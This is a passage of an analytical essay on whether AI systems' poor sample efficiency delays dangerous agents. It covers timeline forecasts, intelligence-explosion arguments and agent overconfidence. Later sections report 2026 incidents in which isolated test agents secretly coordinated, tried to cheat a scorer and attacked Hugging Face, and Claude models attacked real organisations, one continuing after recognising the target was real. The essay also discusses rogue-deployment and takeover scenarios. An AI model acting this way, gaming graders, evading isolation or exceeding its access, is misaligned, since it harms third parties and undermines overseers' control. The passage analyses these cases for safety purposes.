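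The savings also don't seem to grow with the amount of data. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the loss fell at nearly the same rate under each method as the data increased. If this continues, the methods will save roughly the same factor on a corpus of any size. That would be useful, but it wouldn't put machines on the different scaling curve that Patel thinks people are on. Researchers would need about ten independent improvements, each cutting the data requirement to a third, to close a 70,000-fold gap this way.

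World models have had more dramatic results in games, but a similar jump in language pretraining is unlikely. EfficientZero V2 gained so much because it learned to predict its observations, and language models already do this when they learn to predict each token of their text. Predicting observations could help more in reinforcement learning on long tasks, which is the type of training that matters most for agents and where a model may still get only one grade for a million tokens of work.

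*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024), a pseudonymous essay, proposes to achieve a larger jump in sample efficiency by training extremely large networks on small, varied datasets and changing the weights much more than usual at each step. Gwern expects such a network to perform badly and memorise little for most of its training, then suddenly start to generalise as people do. Kim and colleagues' results are slightly encouraging, because very large networks did learn well from little text once the researchers prevented memorisation. But the improvement was gradual and levelled off, and the researchers didn't use the training schedule Gwern proposes. Gwern rates the idea "unlikely" to be correct, and a proper test would require a network with several trillion parameters.

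## Forecasts of when dangerous agents could arrive

Even if every data-saving method tested so far worked at full strength, language models would probably still need hundreds of times as much text as a child does. Whether this puts dangerous agents decades away depends on how soon someone finds a better method and whether agents need one. People who largely agree about the gap disagree about both questions. Most of them forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, rather than dangerous agents. An agent might do serious harm before AGI arrives, even if AGI is decades away.

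### Far away, or close and hard to see

In October 2025 Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, using a definition that requires AGI to learn from as little data as people do. Bouchard also lists six unsolved research problems: data efficiency, generalisation, continual learning, reliability, learning from video and hierarchical planning (breaking a task into nested smaller tasks). If scaling up language models solves none of these, AGI will require several scientific discoveries.

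This implies a distant date only if the discoveries will be slow to arrive, but Bouchard says that nobody can predict progress in basic research, and that it is impossible to say whether AGI is 30, 60, 90 or 120 years away. Someone that uncertain about the later dates can't easily be 99.9% sure that AGI won't arrive in the next seven years. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in any of the next 120 years, the chance of it arriving in the first seven would be about 6%.

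Bouchard's other reason for confidence is that a new method would need more than seven years to grow from a first paper into a working AGI. Byrnes replied that language models went from a paper or two in 2018 to solving unseen olympiad problems in 2025. Bouchard answered that they still weren't AGI after those seven years. That is true, but Byrnes was only arguing that such a rapid rise isn't extremely unlikely, and the history of language models supports that.

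Some of Bouchard's evidence is also out of date. Bouchard noted that the best systems scored under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and proposed a newly released video game as a test that they would fail. Leading models now score over 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and finish nearly all the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3. But they haven't passed Bouchard's test on newly released commercial games, and continual learning is still an open problem.

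Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that current methods lack something fundamental, but he finds this alarming because the brain shows that an algorithm can learn from one lifetime of experience, so a much better algorithm than today's is possible. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he defends a version of an older scenario, associated with AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch. His median date for AGI is somewhat later than 2032.

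The brain proves that such an algorithm exists, but not that anyone will find it soon. Birds had shown that flight was possible for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Byrnes therefore also has to assume that researchers can find the algorithm soon. He considers the objection that someone would already have found it, and concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that sudden breakthroughs are rare for technologies that could be extremely profitable. His counterexamples include the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and wheels on suitcases. These are weak comparisons, because few people were trying to improve suitcases, while thousands of well-paid researchers are trying to improve machine learning. His case is stronger if most of those researchers are only trying to improve language models.

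Byrnes has said that sample efficiency isn't his main reason for expecting low hardware requirements. He starts from an estimate of how much computation the brain does. A common middle estimate is 10¹⁵ operations a second, although published estimates vary enormously. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

Meta used more than that for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters:

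6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 36 such lifetimes.

A gaming card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would take over 300 years to perform 10²⁴. One card could learn as fast as a person only if the brain's useful computation were at most a tenth of the middle estimate. A thousand such cards would finish the 10²⁴ operations in about four months, and the leading AI companies have far more computing power than that. If a machine could learn with as little computation as this estimate assigns to a person, these companies could train it on the hardware they already own.

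The LessWrong post that disputes the premise rejects that condition. Its author attributes most of the gap to priors, the size of the brain and a few missing components, and expects developers to close the rest by using more computing power on each observation. The author thinks training an AGI would take at least 1,000 times as much computing power as the best gaming card can supply, and possibly far more. The resulting forecast falls between the other two. The author expects progress to continue without a new paradigm, but unevenly, with superhuman programmers arriving well before agents that have lasting memories of their experience. This forecast assumes that developers can combine the missing components and make them work in open-ended settings, which nobody has yet shown. The disagreement with Byrnes over computing power also matters for policy, because governments could restrict dangerous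 training by controlling chips only if that training needs a lot of them.

### Paying for training once

Poor sample efficiency might not delay AI's effect on the economy, because a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes a hypothetical person who must read every public GitHub repository before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train this person, because they would be old before they finished and could then work on only one project at a time. But a company can train a model on that code using thousands of chips at once, and every copy of the model then has the skill.

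If teaching a skill costs F, each use costs c to run, and users need the skill n times, then the cost per use is

F/n + c.

Suppose teaching an AI system a skill costs $1 million in expert time and computing. If people use the skill 10 million times, teaching adds 10 cents to the cost of each use. If only one laboratory needs it, for 200 microscope slides, teaching adds $5,000 per slide. Making learning 100 times more efficient would save less than 10 cents per use in the first case and $4,950 per slide in the second.

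Poor sample efficiency therefore matters most for work that is rare, local or constantly changing. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a standard image-classification problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that the biologist will have another small task next week. People are valuable partly because an employer doesn't need to build a training pipeline for each such task.

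He thinks this is true of most jobs, and that even software engineering regularly involves problems far from anything in the training data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he says he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI will make them more productive.

The macrophage example is less convincing if the model can learn the task in context. A biologist could then put a dozen labelled slides in the prompt instead of retraining the model. Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models have become much better at this type of learning since December 2025, but nobody has shown that the improvement extends to microscope slides or to knowledge about one workplace that builds up over months.

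Patel expected AGI within a decade or two, and thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He expected continual learning to arrive gradually, as in-context learning did. He thought one company would release a partial version and the others would soon copy and improve it, so no company would get a runaway lead. Gradual arrival is another assumption that doesn't follow from the premise. Byrnes could accept everything Patel says about current models and still expect the missing algorithm to arrive all at once.

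Patel argues that AI companies' spending supports long timelines. If they expected to have a human-like learner soon, they wouldn't pay to teach models to use Excel and web browsers, because the learner would pick these up on the job. But a company that expected such a learner in three years would still want something to sell in the meantime. Patel also grants that it makes sense to teach widely used tools once instead of having every copy learn them separately. The spending suggests that the companies don't expect such a learner within months, but it is weak evidence about the next five years.

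### Having AI systems invent the better learner

AI companies might not need to solve sample efficiency themselves if they can first automate AI research. Patel calls it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. The most detailed answer to this objection is *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might transform society. Forethought expects companies to scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. It then expects a software intelligence explosion inside a data centre, after which AI would learn the jobs in the rest of the economy.

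Forethought accepts the premise, and expects it still to hold when the explosion starts. It marks the start by the point at which a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The systems would still learn less from each example than people do, but they would be far more numerous, faster and better read. People would keep doing the parts of the research for which there is little data. In a footnote, Forethought estimates the effect on speed. If AI raises the total amount of research labour tenfold, and labour accounts for about half of progress (computing power accounts for the rest), then software progress speeds up by a factor of

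10^0.5 ≈ 3.

Overall AI progress, which also depends on hardware, would roughly double in speed.

A reader of the essay doubted that the explosion could start this way. Good research requires taste, an instinct for which ideas are worth pursuing, and the reader suspected that only an efficient learner can keep its taste current in a rapidly changing field. The little evidence there is, from two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, supports this concern. Forethought itself says that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of code to learn from but few records of good judgement. Its argument is mostly about what happens after AI research is automated, so it gives little support for an early date.

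### Trained networks and learning algorithms

The most important step in Forethought's argument is distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can train a network for either game. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, a physicist would need years of further study to practise medicine, but the same brain could have learned either subject. So even if the networks in the data centre have no skill in plumbing or tax law, an efficient learning algorithm developed there could quickly train networks in both.

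The distinction is sound, but most of the examples show only that an algorithm can learn in a new domain, not that it learns quickly there. Transformers learned to control robots and AlphaZero learned chess, but both needed enormous amounts of practice. An algorithm can also be efficient on some tasks and useless on others, as EfficientZero V2 was on different Atari games, so a prior that helps an agent learn programming quickly might not help it learn plumbing.

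Forethought's best example of a general learning algorithm is human learning, since people whose ancestors evolved on the savanna can learn algebra and accounting from little data. Forethought thinks AI companies could search for a similarly general algorithm more deliberately than evolution did. Automated researchers would develop an algorithm on mathematics and programming, test it on very different digital tasks, such as *World of Warcraft* or obscure government software, and on a few physical tasks, and revise it whenever it failed to transfer. They might not succeed, but they would quickly find out whether an algorithm worked only on the tasks they had used to develop it.

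A good learner would still need some data about each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience, or about 700,000 hours at 40 hours a week. That is far more than a person needs to learn almost any occupation, but it may be much too little for today's algorithms, since robot developers have already collected more. Forethought's estimate that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion therefore depends almost entirely on the new algorithm.

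The estimate also depends on companies sharing private data that gives them an advantage over their rivals. Forethought suggests that they might do so under exclusive contracts, so that each company alone could use the system trained on its data. It grants that some companies would still refuse, and that employees may not want to help train their replacements.

### The paradigm tax

Automated researchers would create a difficulty for themselves by succeeding. Forethought calls it the paradigm tax, and it arises as follows:

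1. AI systems match human researchers partly because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use current techniques.
2. The systems invent a new technique, which might be as important as the transformer.
3. No human-written material about it exists. The systems that invented it can write a few papers, but a learner with poor sample efficiency doesn't get much from a few papers.
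4. The next systems are therefore worse at using the new technique than the old one, and may fall below human researchers again.

Developers can address models' poor sample efficiency by having AI systems write a lot of varied material about each new technique, or by improving how models learn. Either would take time and computing power. Developers could also avoid techniques that are hard to teach to models, but then they might miss the best ones.

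The experiments with invented facts suggest that AI systems could write enough training documents to make up for poor sample efficiency, because a few dozen to a few hundred varied documents were enough to teach a model each fact. A new training technique is much more complicated than a fact about an imaginary metal, but even a million documents of 1,000 tokens each would total only a billion tokens, a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus. The quality of the documents may be a more serious problem than the quantity, because a model can learn from them only what the systems writing them already understand.

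Forethought describes a related slowdown in improvements to the quality of training data in general. Companies can currently improve their data by paying for better human work. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Once AI systems surpass the best people, companies can no longer buy better examples from humans, and the systems will have to produce their own by thinking for longer or by practising on problems whose answers they can check.

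Forethought thinks these obstacles would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it from accelerating. A footnote in its *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* gives an example in which AI would otherwise take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the obstacles make each stage 50% longer, the stages take six months and one and a half months, so the second still takes a quarter as long as the first. Forethought would be surprised if the total time more than doubled.

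This arithmetic assumes that every stage becomes harder by about the same proportion, which may be wrong for the paradigm tax. The first new techniques would probably resemble current ones, so human writing would still help, but later ones might have little in common with anything people have written about. If the later stage took four times as long instead of 1.5 times, it would last four months, and most of the acceleration would be lost. But systems that learned better at each stage would master the next technique more easily, which would reduce the tax.

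Computing power is a bigger problem for the argument. Most of the tested ways to save data use more computation, thousands of times more in Kim and colleagues' case, so automated researchers couldn't close the whole gap that way without new chips. They would need an algorithm that saves data without using much more computation. Byrnes expects such an algorithm, though the LessWrong post doubts it. Forethought's argument relies on one without stating this explicitly.

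Forethought discusses a related limit, which is that some improvements to algorithms only work, or work much better, in larger training runs. If the largest run stopped growing, software might improve only half as fast. In Forethought's models, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles, and progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Halving r would therefore prevent an explosion if r were otherwise between 1 and 2. Forethought says this is very plausible but classifies it as a shortage of computing power rather than data.

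### Data that doesn't exist yet

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that better sample efficiency wouldn't be enough, because most tasks have no data for a system to learn from. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects an isolated data centre to produce systems that score ever higher on its own tests without becoming much better at anything outside.

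Reed says programming is unusual because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most tasks, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. Training a model on what people have written about negotiation is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that without the internet, getting models to program as well as they do today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other occupations are in that position now.

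Reed's account of current training fits this. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for reinforcement learning, where an engineer typically spends a week fixing a single weakness in a leading model. In May 2026 he had seen no convincing evidence that reinforcement learning generalises beyond what developers train for. Astra's performance on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games has since provided some convincing evidence, but only for small games.

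Reed and Forethought disagree less than their titles suggest. Both say that AI systems would need real data about real jobs, and that much of it doesn't exist yet. Reed grants that an AI company could hire workers and have them wear cameras, which is close to Forethought's plan. He is right that even a huge improvement in sample efficiency is useless with no data, but this proves little, because a person starting a new job has no records of it either. A good learner can produce its own data by watching a colleague, asking questions and trying things.

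The disagreement is therefore mostly about speed. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. He thinks it would take months to collect enough data to begin, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use the new type of data would take longer still. He expects such delays to add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce human experts and that rushing it would only produce "slop". Tom Davidson of Forethought expects strong commercial incentives to overcome these obstacles. McIntyre's experience is good evidence about the present, but the obstacles he describes arise largely because models need carefully prepared examples, and a system that learned as people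 do could use messy recordings like those in Reed's example.

Reed therefore needs to show that nobody could develop such a system in a data centre. He argues that automated researchers can't tell which of two continual-learning algorithms is better without a varied set of real problems to test them on. He notes that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass the automatic grading in SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. If automatic tests are that unreliable for programming, they are probably worse for work that is harder to check.

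Both sides appeal to evolution. Reed says that evolution had real and varied problems to work with, while Forethought says that it never selected for skill at algebra. Both points are correct, and together they suggest that the problems used to develop a learning algorithm need to be varied but needn't resemble its later uses. It's an open question whether digital tasks are varied enough, but AI companies aren't limited to them. They have millions of users and could try a promising algorithm on a few hundred real jobs. That would take time, but much less than deploying AI throughout the economy.

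Reed's remaining argument applies even to a perfect learner. Some information, such as what customers will pay for a product that nobody has made, doesn't exist until someone offers the product for sale, so no simulation can include it. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could emerge from an isolated data centre already knowing how to run any business. But human entrepreneurs lack the same information, so its absence doesn't prevent AI from matching them. On balance, Reed gives good reasons to replace Forethought's forecast of months with one of a year or several years, but not to expect decades.

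### What timeline models assume

Few quantitative forecasts include sample efficiency directly. The best-known exception is a 2020 report on "biological anchors" by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In simplified form, it estimated the computation needed to train a transformative AI system as

operations per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points.

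The middle term is the effective horizon, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change in a system's behaviour was an improvement. This is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that runs a company. Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years, and making the horizon 1,000 times longer multiplies the required computation by 1,000. That delays the forecast by about five years if the computing power available for training grows fourfold a year (4⁵ = 1,024), or about 20 years if it only doubles every two years.

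Cotra's median forecast in 2020 was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, mostly because of further thought rather than new events. She had originally thought that a transformative system would probably need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that developers might have to train this ability over long horizons. By 2022 she found it more plausible that a system could do without this ability. Much of the disagreement between Patel and the people who use the copying argument is about whether a system needs it.

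Many recent forecasts instead extrapolate the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The length grew 1,440-fold in roughly four years, doubling about every four and a half months. At that rate, AI systems would reach 100-hour tasks about 14 months after the 12-hour ones, in the spring of 2027. Cotra, who now works at METR, the research organisation that measures these task lengths, thought it was not unreasonable to expect 100 hours by the end of 2026.

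These extrapolations don't account for sample efficiency, so a system that learned a skill from a million examples counts the same as one that learned it from ten. This is sensible if only the resulting ability matters, but it assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue. Some of the progress came from expert data that companies bought for one skill after another. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, where such data is easiest to get and answers are easiest to check.

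Models of a software intelligence explosion have a similar weakness. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* counts better data as a software improvement, along with better network designs and training methods. In a later essay, Forethought acknowledges that much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data. If so, past software progress is a poor guide to what automated researchers could achieve without new human experts to learn from, and forecasts based on that progress are probably too early.

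Longer tasks should show how much the omission matters. Someone who spends 100 hours on a project usually learns a lot from it, and much of what they do in the last week depends on what went wrong in the first. If poor learning from experience is a serious limit on agents, the doubling should slow as tasks grow from days to weeks. If it continues at the same rate, either models can learn enough in context or most long tasks require less learning than Patel thinks.

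## Whether an agent must learn well to be dangerous

The reassuring argument depends on the assumption that an agent would have to learn well before it could do serious harm. Forecasts of AGI don't settle how well it would have to learn. In 2026 several people debated a similar question in the comments on a LessWrong post by Tim Hua, and security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer provided some evidence.

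### Overconfidence and learning from mistakes

Hua argues in *Overconfidence from early transformative AIs is a neglected, tractable, and existential problem* that the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society will probably help people build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. If these systems overestimate their ability to make a superintelligence safe, the result could be disastrous even if their goals exactly match their users'. A system is overconfident in this sense if, for example, only 60% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true.

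A commenter, JG, replied that a dangerous agent would notice its own overconfidence after a few mistakes and correct it. JG argued that endangering the whole world takes a lot of ability, and that the only plausible way for a roughly human-level system to do it is to build a superintelligence. That research requires constantly learning from evidence and making many decisions about what to try next, so an agent that was always overconfident would keep pursuing dead ends. The correction is also easy, since the agent only has to lower its estimates. JG therefore thinks that fixing the minor flaws of weak systems does not reduce the risk of extinction.

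Arithmetic supports JG's claim that the flaw is easy to detect. Suppose an agent makes 20 unrelated predictions with 90% confidence, and 8 turn out to be wrong. A well-calibrated agent would make 2 errors on average, and 8 or more only about once in 2,400 such sets. An agent doesn't need to be an efficient learner to count its errors and see that something is wrong.

The main opponent, FS, expects the first dangerous agents to notice their overconfidence but doubts that they could fix it without getting worse at something else. FS points out that the most successful people are usually not the best calibrated. JG attributes this to selection, since people who take big risks and win become famous. FS agrees that an agent could correct its estimates on any type of question. For instance, it could improve its predictions of blood test results for patients with chest pain by testing itself on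 old cases and adjusting for its errors. But it might not do this where results are expensive to get, where people can spot a pattern that it misses, or where it didn't think the question was important until the world changed.

FS gives about a 30% chance that the first AI systems capable of such dangerous things will be much less sample-efficient than people, and therefore much worse at learning from their mistakes. This is a guess, but anyone who accepts it must give at least a 30% chance that the second step of the reassuring argument is false. The remaining 70% doesn't support that step, because it includes futures in which developers improve the learning method before anyone finds out whether a poor learner could be dangerous.

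JG and FS disagreed partly because they meant different things by overconfidence. JG meant a general tendency, and granted that agents might predict badly where they have little data, which was much of what worried FS. An agent could have a good record overall and poor judgement where it matters most. Suppose it is 90% confident about everything, but right 88% of the time on questions it can check and 50% of the time on those it can't. Based on its record, it would lower its confidence by two percentage points and remain far too confident about the questions it can't check.

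Hua raised the same possibility and noted that current models are already overconfident. One suggested cause is reinforcement learning that rewards every step of a successful attempt, including the bad ones, which could teach a model that whatever it does is right. JG answered that today's systems lack online learning (called continual learning here), and that adding it would make their current overconfidence a poor guide to the future. JG's optimism on this point therefore depends on agents acquiring continual learning before they become dangerous.

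The proposed remedy also depends on how well models generalise. Hua suggests using forecasting to test calibration. Another commenter noted that there would be plenty of training data, because a model could predict how a patient's illness will develop, whether a clinical trial will finish or whether a change will break a program. But a model might learn to forecast clinical trials very well and still overrate its own research, which is what worries Hua.

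A commenter named Buck took a position between the two. He thinks that systems capable of taking over could probably handle their own overconfidence, but that earlier, weaker systems may affect the situation in which people create the more capable ones. This seems right, because an AI research assistant that wrongly approves a safety method can make a later takeover more likely even if it couldn't take over.

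### Covering the Sahara with solar panels

FS gave three examples of dangerous projects: building a more capable successor, doing significant biological engineering, and managing a globally important infrastructure project, such as covering the Sahara with solar panels. FS didn't work through the solar project, but it is a useful example because so much of the work is ordinary.

| Part of the project | What broad training could supply | What the agent would have to learn during the project |
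|---|---|---|
| Design | Electrical engineering, standard layouts | How quickly the local sand damages the panels |
| Purchasing | Contract law, typical prices | Which suppliers deliver late |
| Construction | Scheduling, common causes of delay | Why one crew's foundations keep shifting |
| Politics | Languages, history, national laws | Which officials keep their promises |
| Side effects | Climate science | Whether rainfall is changing |

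Developers could pay once to teach a model most of the skills in the middle column, because thousands of other customers would use them too. The right-hand column requires learning on the job, but the agent may not have to learn quickly. If the project consists of 10,000 similar blocks of panels, and the agent needs 100 blocks to learn what an experienced builder would learn from 5, it would build 95 extra blocks badly, or about 1% of the total. In a project this large and repetitive, poor sample efficiency would raise the cost but wouldn't prevent the agent from finishing.

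Learning well would matter more in the politics of the project, where each negotiation is different and a government might cancel the project after one serious mistake. The agent could keep notes and learn from them in context, as the chess-opening system did with its textbook, but nobody has shown that this works over years of dealing with the same people.

The side effects are different again, because the agent might get no second attempt. Dark panels absorb more sunlight than pale sand, so covering a large enough area could change winds and rainfall far away. An agent could finish the whole project competently while being wrong about these effects. Fast learning would help only if the agent first built a small part and watched for weak signs of trouble, and an overconfident agent would see little reason to do that.

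Small errors in confidence can also add up. Suppose the project requires 200 irreversible decisions, and each carries a 1% chance of a serious accident, which the agent estimates at 0.1%. By its own estimates, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%,

while the real chance is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

A project that people welcome is a poor model of an attempt to seize power, because in such a project nobody is trying to outwit the agent. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, argues that speed, memory and superior planning could be enough to make an AI system dangerous, even if it could improve itself only slightly and had no radically new technology. It compares the system to an army, which can win without being better in every respect. But the essay assumes that the system has a far more accurate world model than people do in the areas that matter for competing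 over resources. It therefore leaves open whether a poor learner could acquire such a model, or keep it accurate once its opponents changed their behaviour.

### Attacks on real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to cheat the automatic scorer.

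Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this happened in six of the 141,006 test runs that the company reviewed, and affected three organisations. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the tests.

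Tests normally leave a model's weights unchanged, so these agents presumably learned only in context. A system therefore doesn't need continual learning to cause real damage. OpenAI's agents partly substituted for it by sending one another more than 70,000 messages and files, which let other agents use one agent's discoveries after its run had ended. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Wijk and colleagues think that even long-lived agents of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the results alone. A large group that shares its notes may therefore overcome some of its members' limits.

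The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way. They spent much of their joint effort evading this nonexistent check, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This is close to what FS described, since capable agents acted for days on a mistaken belief and had little opportunity to test it. It doesn't refute JG, who was talking about agents that could endanger the whole world.

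One of the Claude incidents shows overconfidence even more clearly. Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its planned action would be an unacceptable attack if carried out on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. That date was correct, but a model whose training data ended earlier might well find it suspicious. Anthropic reports that the model never revisited this conclusion and interpreted later signs of real activity as part of the exercise. Its attack reached 15 real systems. The prompt had misled it, but Anthropic thinks a person would probably have realised what was happening.

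Better learning from evidence wouldn't have prevented the incident with Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued anyway. In two runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. A newer research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, though Anthropic says it should have stopped sooner. As Anthropic acknowledges, three models in three different situations are too few to show that newer models behave better.

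When Wijk and colleagues investigated the OpenAI incident, they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors and written better-calibrated reports. This supports Buck's point about earlier systems, because people already depend on AI systems with poor judgement to find out whether other AI systems are safe.

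### From an attack to a lasting loss of control

An agent that breaks into a company's computers for a few days does harm, but people can still shut it down. In a lasting loss of control, they no longer could. The 2026 incidents are much weaker evidence about that risk. Anthropic saw no model pursuing a goal of its own, copying itself elsewhere or deliberately trying to escape. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the behaviour of OpenAI's agents was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face had lost momentum by 12 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the coordinators the investigators had identified.

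Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, nevertheless found the incident alarming. In a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, it felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months leading agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, in which copies keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. These copies could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gain control of its AI development as the company handed more work to AI. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems.

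One reader listed possible ways to take over, from a robot coup to biological weapons, and thought that most would not be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra had probably given that timeframe only for the first stage, the hidden deployment. Cotra's estimate of 50% is an impression with no defined scale, but she is one of the few outsiders who have studied the transcripts.

Poor learning would be a much bigger handicap in this scenario than it was in July. A rogue deployment would have to survive for months while the company replaced its software, investigated odd behaviour and changed its security. The July agents used their main message board for about five days of the period the investigators studied, and Cotra says they weren't trying very hard to be stealthy. But in her scenario the company would keep training newer models, and if those joined the rogue group, the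 group would gain abilities its older members could never have learned themselves.

An overconfident agent might also try to take over too early. A commenter under Hua's post therefore expects more visible failures than traditional takeover stories suggest, because the first misaligned agents would misjudge their chances and fail partway through. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If people stop using such agents after the first failure, the total risk is 5%. If they carry on through 20 attempts, it is

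1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

So the fact that agents learn badly from their mistakes is reassuring only if people learn well from those mistakes. Hua is suspicious of any argument that a flaw should be left in place because the small disasters it causes would serve as warnings. He suggests getting warnings from experiments instead, for example by removing one part of a model's safety training and seeing whether the model starts to describe hostile goals.

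### Caution in unfamiliar situations

The same limits that may hinder a hostile agent can make a well-meant one less safe. Benjamin Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that many safety failures happen because a system behaves wrongly in situations unlike those in its training. He mentions a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian partly because it failed to identify someone crossing outside a normal crosswalk. Similarly, a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may comply when a user words one in an unusual way.

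More training helps but can't cover every situation. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an otherwise empty counter and then finds a vase there. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. A person would know from other experience, so a better prior would solve this problem, but the world will always contain something the prior doesn't cover. Plaut wants agents to recognise such situations, ask for help, and do something safe or nothing until help arrives.

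He and his colleagues tested this with CoinRun, a simple game in which the player jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall, still avoiding every enemy on the way. Its skill carried over to the new levels, but it had learned the wrong goal.

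The researchers then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level. Elaborate methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. In one of the two best methods, the agent asked for help when it gave no action a high probability. In the other, it had a small fixed chance of asking at every step. With a chance of 1%, an agent has a 39% probability of asking within 50 steps and 95% within 300, so a stuck agent is more likely to ask than one that finishes quickly. Plaut calls the success of all the methods moderate at best, and notes that random asking works only because running to the wall is harmless. An agent whose mistaken goal caused immediate damage might ask too late.

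Asking for help when unsure has a different weakness, because an overconfident agent won't be unsure when it should be. Mythos 5 considered the right question but answered it wrongly without asking anyone. A request for help might have prevented that incident, but probably not the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents knew their actions were out of bounds. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would avoid asking. He intends his method for training, where developers could make an agent uncertain about its own objective and so give it a reason to ask. An agent that learned better would need to ask less often, because it would remember each answer.

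### Systems that keep learning after the tests

Continual learning could make agents safer by letting them learn from corrections, but it would also make safety tests less informative. A company can currently test one model and then run millions of copies with the same weights, so every copy starts each session as the system the company tested. If each copy kept what it learned from its work, the copies would become different from one another, and after a few months the company would be running many systems that nobody had tested.

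Small experiments suggest that agents could become less safe as they keep learning. Models that learn new facts one after another often lose earlier ones, and they might lose their safety training in the same way. Learning from bad examples in their work might also cause emergent misalignment. Mixing in old material preserves other skills, so developers could mix safety training into each update. They could also repeat their tests regularly. Both measures would make every update more expensive, and an agent might still change for the worse between tests.

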